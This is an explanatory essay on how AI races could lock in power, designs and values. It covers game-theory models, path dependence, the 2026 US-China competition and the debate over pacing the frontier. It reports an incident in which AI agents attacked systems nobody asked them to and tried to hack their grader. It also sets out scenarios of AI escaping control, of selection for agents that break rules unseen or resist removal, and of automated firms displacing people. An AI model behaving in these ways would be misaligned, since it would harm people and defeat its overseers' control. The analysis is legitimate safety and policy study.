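# How Competition Could Fix the Outcome of AI Before Safety Work Is Done

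## What a race and a lock-in are, and where AI development stands

An AI race is a competition among developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems, in which arriving before rivals is worth so much that it affects how much safety work each of them does. Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards that must be in place before people can rely on a system to do what they intend. It can take time or money or reduce a system's performance, so a developer that does it may give up part of its lead, the distance in months or in capability between it and the next developer. A lock-in is a situation that has become very hard to reverse, whether or not anyone chose it. The concern is that a race could produce a lock-in, settling who holds power, which AI systems are in use and what values those systems have before anyone knows how to make them safe.

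Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the concern to the United States and China. Both countries might race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The three authors argue that a country that races runs three risks: a rival may get there first, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the systems. They also expect racing to weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. Earlier arms races already carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new.

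To get from a race to a lasting bad outcome, one needs three claims, each of which builds on the one before:

1. Competition lowers the care that developers take.
2. The systems that developers deploy first become hard to replace.
3. Safety work that arrives later cannot repair what is already in place.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Competition might make developers more careful, if customers leave a developer after an accident. Early systems might be easy to replace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 in 2025, and most users switched without much trouble. And a system that is hard to replace might still be easy to fix, if developers can send a late discovery in safety research to every user as an update. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about a 34% chance. Disaster is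 far from certain at those odds, but 34% is not a small chance for an outcome that nobody could undo.

Preventing a race from leading to lock-in would not make the race harmless, because a developer in a hurry can still cause an accident. Lock-in can also happen without a race, since a developer with no rivals can deploy a bad system that the world is then stuck with.

### Care or speed

People usually state the claim about care using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers each choose between care (doing all the safety work their system needs) and speed (skipping part of it). The table shows their payoffs, with developer 1's listed first in each pair. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

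| | Developer 2 takes care | Developer 2 chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer 1 chooses speed | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer 2 takes care, developer 1 gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If developer 2 chooses speed, developer 1 gets 0 from care and 1 from speed. Developer 1 therefore gets more from speed whatever developer 2 does, and the same reasoning holds for developer 2. Both choose speed and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, and it can end badly even if no player is reckless or badly informed.

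Suppose customers, insurers or a regulator take back half of what a developer gains by being the only one to cut its safety work, so that each 4 in the table becomes a 2. A developer facing a careful rival now gets 3 from taking care and 2 from hurrying. If the rival hurries, the developer still gets 1 from hurrying and 0 from taking care. This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers take care and one in which both hurry. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

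A developer's best choice in a stag hunt depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to take care. If that probability is *p*, care yields 3*p* on average and speed yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. This threshold rises with the payoff for speeding while the rival takes care. It is two thirds if that payoff is 2.5 instead of 2, and one if the payoff is 3. Above 3, speed is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

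A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma call for different remedies. Two developers in a stag hunt mostly need to see that the other is taking care. In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge doesn't help, because each gains by hurrying even when sure of the other's caution, so the payoffs have to change. Which game the AI race resembles is an open empirical question, and the answer depends on what developers believe the payoffs are. A company that thinks a rushed system would probably escape its control has little reason to rush alone. One that sees the danger as remote and the prize as enormous faces a prisoner's dilemma. Both games are also very simplified. Richer models, such as the one Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built for AI development, let many teams each choose how much care to take.

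### How a few early choices can settle an outcome

The claim that early systems become hard to replace rests on path dependence, which means that early and sometimes accidental events influence which outcome a process settles into. The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of this idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. An event as trivial as a dog running into the road may decide which side gains the lead, and once enough drivers use that side, everyone else does too.

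In the model itself, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers are type R and naturally prefer A, and the other half are type S and naturally prefer B. Each buys whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and nobody switches afterwards. The essential assumption is increasing returns, meaning that each purchase makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, for instance because experience in use leads to better versions.

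Suppose an R-buyer starts out valuing A at 10 and B at 5, an S-buyer starts out valuing A at 5 and B at 10, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 2 to its value. An S-buyer will then choose A once it is three purchases ahead, because that lead adds 6 and the buyer's initial preference for B is worth only 5. Likewise, an R-buyer will choose B once it is three ahead. Here are the same ten buyers, five of each type, in one order and then in reverse.

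| Order of arrival | What they buy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R S R R S R R S S S | A B A A B A A A A A | A 8, B 2 |
| S S S R R S R R S R | B B B B B B B B B B | A 0, B 10 |

In the upper row, A leads by three after the seventh buyer, and the last three S-buyers choose A even though they naturally prefer B. In the lower row, the first three buyers happen to be S-buyers, which is enough to give B the whole market. The buyers' tastes and the technologies are the same in both rows.

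Until one side is three ahead, each sale is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If A leads by *x*, its chance of taking the market is (*x* + 3)/6. That chance is one half at the start, two thirds when A leads by one and five sixths when it leads by two. On average, it takes nine buyers for one side to get three ahead, which decides the outcome for all later buyers.

Reversal gets more expensive as time passes. After the seventh purchase in the upper row, a subsidy on B of slightly more than 1 would win back the next S-buyer. After the tenth, it would take more than 7, and each further sale of A adds another 2. Arthur therefore concluded that small taxes and subsidies cannot shift a market that has already locked in. The winner also need not be the better technology. His examples include the petrol engine, which gained a small lead over steam in North America between 1896 and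 1898 and never lost it, although steam might have served as well with equal development. Other economists dispute several of the classic cases.

Arthur's lock-in result holds only under certain conditions. If a technology gets more expensive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when good dam sites run out, the two options end up sharing the market and early accidents have no lasting effect. The options can also share the market if the gains from experience level off. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns or prices the technologies, which is untrue of AI, where a company that has fallen behind can cut its prices or copy the leader. But the buyers in his model consider only the present, and he found that the tendency to lock in can grow stronger when they also try to guess what later buyers will choose.

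### Power, designs and values

Writers on AI use "lock-in" for at least three things, and evidence about one may tell us very little about another.

One thing that could be locked in is power, meaning who gets to decide and whether anyone can still remove them. Rendall and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive advantage in AI could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, and how a system beyond human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy. This would not require increasing returns to adoption. The leader would only need to be able to stop challengers, by force or by staying ahead permanently. Some analysts doubt that such an advantage could last, because they expect rivals would steal the technology or find countermeasures.

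Technical designs fit Arthur's model most closely. Britain's railways adopted a narrow gauge that suited early traffic, and they kept it because tracks and wagons already matched it. The programming language FORTRAN survived for similar reasons. In AI, deep learning has been the dominant design for at least a decade. Its performance improves with more data and computing power, and chips, software and the training of engineers have developed around it. If another design proved much easier to make safe, it would start far behind deep learning.

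A system also has values, meaning what it aims at, what it refuses, and whose interests it weighs. These come from training, and two systems of the same design can have completely different values. Values could also outlast the system that first had them, because developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones, and a bias in today's model might pass unnoticed into its successor.

Either of these can happen without the other. A single government could hold all the power and still replace its AI systems every year. A hundred companies could compete fiercely while all relying on the same design, or on systems that had picked up the same values from the same training data.

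### The race in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models on the market. Their leading models are proprietary, so customers can use them but cannot download the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The strongest Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, publish their models' weights for anyone to run.

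One way to measure how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones is to count the time since a proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave a slightly larger figure for the Chinese models. The gap is wider for skill at attacking and defending computer systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in this area but was still more than half a year behind.

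Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by between three and seven months, but that range applies to a race at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They ask what the gap would be if American companies turned to pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Chinese developers might then slow down too, at least in part, because they learn from American models.

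American political leaders, at least, treat the contest as something somebody will win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they also note that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The best-known measure of how fast the most advanced AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the horizon on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The pace has increased. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a doubling time of about seven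 months for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the years since 2023.

The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those timings could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

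A more serious doubt is whether tasks with checkable answers resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR also had models design evaluations for its researchers. None was good enough to use, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), although the best had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

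Even so, the doubling rate shows roughly how much a lead matters. If followers moved along the same curve, a developer 93 days behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind could handle tasks between a quarter and a third as long. A developer that paused development for three months of safety testing while its rivals continued would lose most of one doubling relative to them.

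## Two answers to a race someone will win: slow down together or stay ahead

Two camps agree that whoever first builds very capable AI will gain a great deal, and that a developer that pauses alone will fall behind. One camp therefore wants the rivals to slow down together. The other wants the United States to stay ahead, and fears that a slowdown would let China build such AI first.

### A ban or a slower pace

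Some people who want to slow down AI development want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Others want companies to keep building more capable systems, but more slowly.

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The ban would not cover today's chatbots and medical tools. It would put the burden of proof on the builders, much as drug law does. Supporters of an international agreement along these lines admit that it would mean giving up useful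 AI, ceding the American technological lead and hurting financial markets, but they think a race would be worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) uses an analogy to explain why a lower speed would not satisfy this group. A driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is, would still be in danger after slowing to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he writes.

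Many people who build AI systems want a slower pace. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures when Fortune (2026) covered it, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories think AI may soon automate AI research and see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore "need the option to buy time", but each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

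They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, not that anyone slow down now.

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Most of their colleagues did not sign, at least at first. According to a count from the evening of the release, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

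Some who signed also had doubts. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Schulman's reason makes most sense if the race is a stag hunt, in which developers hold back once they see that their rivals are willing to. Leo Gao of OpenAI was gloomier and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

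The argument reached the general public in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Alignment means getting a system to aim at what people intend.

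### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, a few days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published the most detailed case for a slower pace, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

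His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

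Amodei also explained why he thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant failures, and he thinks studying them for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

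Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with his call for a slowdown within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had disagreed two days earlier.

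Agreeing committed them to little, since the essay didn't specify a speed. Amodei was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and announced that Anthropic would try out a small limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

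Häggström considers this slowdown so small that he changed his image to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capability levels. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, less than the time METR's time horizon takes to double. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first step.

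He still rejects a ban. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Häggström differ partly over whether slowing down would make the danger easier to see. If safety research on today's models can show where the danger lies, slowing down gives developers more time to avoid it. Otherwise, it only delays the danger, and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet counts in favour of stopping.

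### How far the leader can afford to slow down

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. A Chinese lead, he writes, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Those projects would run the misalignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they got through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage at length and disputes it.

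Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by three to seven months, and Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. Even if American companies used their whole lead for this, they would be at least five months short. The actual margin could be wider if Chinese developers, who learn from American models, slowed down when those models did. But to get a full year, the democracies would still have to lengthen their lead or persuade China to slow down with them.

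Amodei proposes both slowing down together and staying ahead, but each makes the other harder. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wanted the United States to sell China no advanced chips or chip-making machinery, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked his essay. To Beijing, limiting China's chips so that America has time to be careful looks much like a plan to keep China behind. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so hostile words have not ruled out all cooperation.

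Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in models becomes military domination. Different countries could lead in cyber attack, robotics and the use of AI in factories. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. And Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that AI will obey whichever state owns it.

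### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the classic case for staying ahead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, compressing a decade of progress into a year or less, and expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to win, and by a wide margin. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety if something looked wrong and still be 18 months ahead, while a lead of two months would leave no time to spare. He therefore wanted them to secure a large lead first, above all by stopping the theft of model weights and research secrets, and then offer rivals a settlement from a position of strength.

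Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wants to use a lead to work on safety. Both arguments assume the lead will be long enough for that, and events have weakened this assumption. In late 2026 the lead is months, not years, and the capability that Aschenbrenner expected it to protect is arriving.

Others who want to stay ahead would not give up any of the lead. Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, says that the United States must be as careful as humanly possible "but we cannot slow down". Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, builds his case on Brose's comparison with the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by producing more of them. But a country that falls behind in AI may never be able to catch up, because better AI builds better AI.

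Suppose a follower stays four months behind the leader on the same capability curve. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If recursive self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader is 16 times as capable. But the follower still reaches each level four months after the leader, so Brose is right only if the leader can do something in those four months that stops the follower for good.

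Much of the moral force of the case for staying ahead comes from the fear of an authoritarian winner. Anthropic makes one of the strongest versions of this case, even though its chief executive wants to slow down. In a paper that sketches two scenarios for 2028, the company wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The company argues that whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern these systems, and that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

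The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the forecasts of disaster. In a 2023 post on his blog *Marginal Revolution*, he argued that nobody is good at predicting where a radical technology will lead, and asked whether waiting would merely produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. By September 2026 he was challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that they already do. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, so they advise buying shares in companies such as Nvidia, which has paid well. But optimists would buy the same shares, and nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so market prices are a poor measure of that risk.

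David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argues that nothing prevents the companies from slowing down today. In a Bloomberg interview relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said that making a safe product is a company's basic duty, and that it should not ask for exemptions from antitrust or liability law in return. He opposes an industry-wide slowdown but would accept audits by truly independent auditors. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that he would rely on product liability, the right of injured people to sue, instead of an approval regime. He also thinks people exaggerate the danger, and says "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

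There is some evidence for Sacks's view. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait without asking for anything. Liability would also change developers' payoffs directly. But these delays are short, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma that takes care risks losing to its rivals. Courts also can't collect more than a company owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit should deter ordinary accidents much better than the catastrophes that Amodei and Coxon have in mind.

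The research organisation RAND has proposed a middle course. It argues that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go, so the United States should pay now to keep its options open. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, this would include safety research, better knowledge of what AI systems at home and abroad can do, and technology for verifying agreements. (Clark co-founded Anthropic and signed the July letter.) Much of this would be useful to either camp.

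### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to secure their survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that together they make a race extremely dangerous, in three ways.

One danger is war, because if China's leaders also believe that superintelligence is decisive, an American project close to success threatens their survival and gives them a reason to sabotage or attack it first. Bauschard similarly writes that Amodei's lead "could look like a closing window" to China, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Another danger is loss of control, because a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces might also overpower its builders.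 The third danger is to liberal democracy, since whoever commands such a system at home would have little to fear from courts or voters.

If all this is right, each state would prefer that nobody races, and would race only because it feared the other would. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It has the structure of a stag hunt, so they conclude that cooperation is achievable.

Whether racing is really self-defeating depends on the size of the risks, as a few invented numbers show.

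| | Race | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control of AI | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of beating the rival, if control holds | 80% | 50% |

Suppose a country values its own victory at 1, loss of control at 0 and its rival's victory at *v*. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) and slowing down 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*). Racing is better when *v* is below about 0.35, meaning the country thinks a rival's victory would be little better than losing control. If the chance of losing control in a race rises from 30% to 45%, slowing down is better even at *v* = 0, where the country considers defeat as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman are in effect arguing that the true risks are in this higher range.

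Their conclusion also depends on both governments believing it. A leader who dismisses the danger of losing control still sees a prisoner's dilemma, and in September President Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI on social media. Smith sees this as the main gap in the safety movement's case, which has yet to frighten either the sceptics or China. A state that trusts its rival's intentions may still fear that the rival will cheat with a secret project, which is why the signatories of the July letter wanted tools for pacing before anyone needed them.

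One way out of the trap is to reject its first premise, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. If it would not be, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to race.

### Who gains from restraint

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are leading. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as an argument for ending open source and for handing "enormous technological and economic power" to Anthropic. Sacks called the industry a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said their requests felt like bargaining. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had made a related case in July, presenting wide access to superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

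The financial motive is plausible. Dayen (2026) argues in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* that slowing down is in the developers' own interest. Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the wish to pace may be sincere, but says it would also give the leading labs useful time to deal with the effects of their own models' progress. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when the essay came out.

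None of this shows that Amodei is wrong. If every company would benefit from a joint slowdown and none from slowing alone, they are in the prisoner's dilemma that the safety argument describes. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but he rejects letting the industry police itself. In a shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei compares METR's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. That is a reason to give the evaluators legal force, which Amodei's November proposals for legislation would partly do.

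The suspicion also conflicts with another common complaint. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the plan would help China. A limit on only the most advanced systems would let everyone who is behind keep catching up, and Anthropic would lose part of its lead. Such a limit would protect the leaders only if something also held the followers back. The suspicion is therefore strongest against chip controls, limits on distillation, and any ban on open-weight models, because these would hold followers back. Amodei has called for the first two, but in July, according to Axios, he stopped short of calling for a blanket ban on open weights.

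The suspicion of self-interest is weakest against people who want a ban. A ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from building the product they are spending the most on, and Hinton and Bengio run neither company. If self-interest discredits an argument, it also counts against the other side, since Brose's company sells AI weapons and Huang's sells chips to everyone in the race.

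### Where the camps disagree on the facts

The disagreement is partly about values. No measurement could settle how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one if both ended with AI under control. But much of the disagreement is about facts.

The camps disagree about how much danger speed adds. Amodei and the signatories of the July letter think AI capabilities could soon advance faster than the means of controlling them. Sacks considers this fear a panic, and Cowen doubts that anyone can forecast such things. In the invented example, increasing the risk of racing from 30% to 45% was enough to reverse the answer for a country that considers defeat as bad as extinction.

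They also disagree about how much extra time would help. Amodei expects a year or two of research on current models to reduce the risk greatly, and Aschenbrenner's margin is useful only if something like this is true. If safety research needs a decade, a lead of a few months makes no difference, which favours a ban. If companies can do the necessary work at full speed, slowing down has drawbacks and no benefit.

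Writers also disagree about how much winning the race would matter. Thiessen and Brose believe the loss of a lead could be permanent. Bauschard doubts that a modest advantage in models would decide much without the factories and armies to use it.

China's intentions may matter most for policy. The case for staying ahead depends on China carrying on even if America slowed. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet set on racing, an American push to stay ahead might prompt it to start. Even if both governments wanted to slow down, they would need to be able to check on each other, and the July letter's signatories say the tools for this do not yet exist.

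## How competition among many AI systems could fix the outcome without a winner

Both camps worry about who will build very capable AI first. Some researchers think people could lose control even if many developers stay roughly level and no AI system plots against anyone. In their scenarios, companies and governments give AI one job after another because their rivals do, and by the time people object, they no longer have the power to take those jobs back.

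If that is right, neither a long lead for one developer nor a ban on superintelligence would be enough. The leading developer could make its own systems safe, but it couldn't stop other companies from replacing people with AI. A ban wouldn't stop them either if much weaker AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people can.

### Why less cautious systems might spread

One version of the argument comes from evolutionary theory. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection doesn't need genes. It needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

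- Variation: the members of a population differ.
- Retention: new members resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

Web browsers meet all three. Chrome spread because it had features that users wanted. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft issued the browser's last version in 2022. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

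AI systems meet the conditions too. Companies give their AI agents different goals and limits. Developers reuse the designs, data and training methods of earlier models, so traits can carry over even when they train a new model from scratch. Users drop the models that do badly and copy the ones that do well.

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, expects that the systems that spread will not be the ones people can trust. He imagines that some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them only not to get caught. The two kinds of agent behave alike nearly all the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, only the agents told not to get caught do it, so their owners earn slightly more and other companies copy the instruction. Similarly, a company can easily drop an agent that it can switch off without trouble,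 but it will hesitate to drop one that its daily operations depend on, so over time the agents still in use will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at the expense of others. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in the same sense. He doesn't mean that an AI system wants anything, and his argument would hold even if none had drives of its own.

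Even a small advantage can let a less cautious variant overtake a cautious one if it lasts. Suppose the less cautious variant starts with 1% of all use, the cautious one has the other 99%, and the less cautious one spreads 10% faster each quarter. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every quarter. They are level when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 quarters. If the less cautious variant spreads 50% faster, they are level after ln 99 / ln 1.5, or about 11 quarters.

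| Quarters | Share if it spreads 10% faster | Share if it spreads 50% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 2% | 21% |
| 12 | 3% | 57% |
| 24 | 9% | 99% |
| 48 | 49% | over 99% |
| 96 | 99% | over 99% |

With the smaller advantage, little seems to change for years. A variant with current share *p* and advantage *s* increases its share in one quarter by *p*(1 − *p*)*s*/(1 + *ps*). The increase is 0.1 percentage points at the start and 2.4 points when the two variants have equal shares. The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more or less common, though nothing in it is specific to biology. The change would be easiest to reverse in the early years, when people would be least likely to notice it.

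The number of rounds of copying matters more than the number of years. If the less cautious variant had a 10% advantage every month instead of every quarter, it would reach half of all use in four years instead of twelve. Developers would replace their models many times in either period, so "variant" here means a trait that passes from one model to the next.

This process differs from Arthur's model of competing technologies, where luck among the first few buyers could decide the winner. Here, the less cautious variant wins whatever its starting share and whichever company introduces it, as long as it keeps its advantage, so a careful start would not protect anyone for long.

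Evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats feed members of their group that found no blood that night, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks doubts that this would help us. Animals that return favours need partners with something to offer, and people may have little to offer systems that are far more capable than they are. Animals also favour their relatives and their own group, and AI systems would resemble one another much more than they resemble us. Any cooperation that evolved among them might therefore leave people out.

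### Companies that trade with one another

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with which AI systems spread, while the AI researcher Andrew Critch looks at what happens to the companies that use them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story that begins with several technology companies selling an assistant that helps managers make decisions. The assistant turns out to be able to do most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it.

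The most automated companies make deals faster than the others, and they increasingly deal with each other. Together they cover materials, construction, property and utilities, and with robots they can build almost anything. Eventually they need nothing from outside their own network, and Critch calls this network a production web. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and customers get plenty of cheap goods.

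Meanwhile, people lose control of the companies. The companies trade in digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Nobody can win an antitrust case against them, because such cases depend on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

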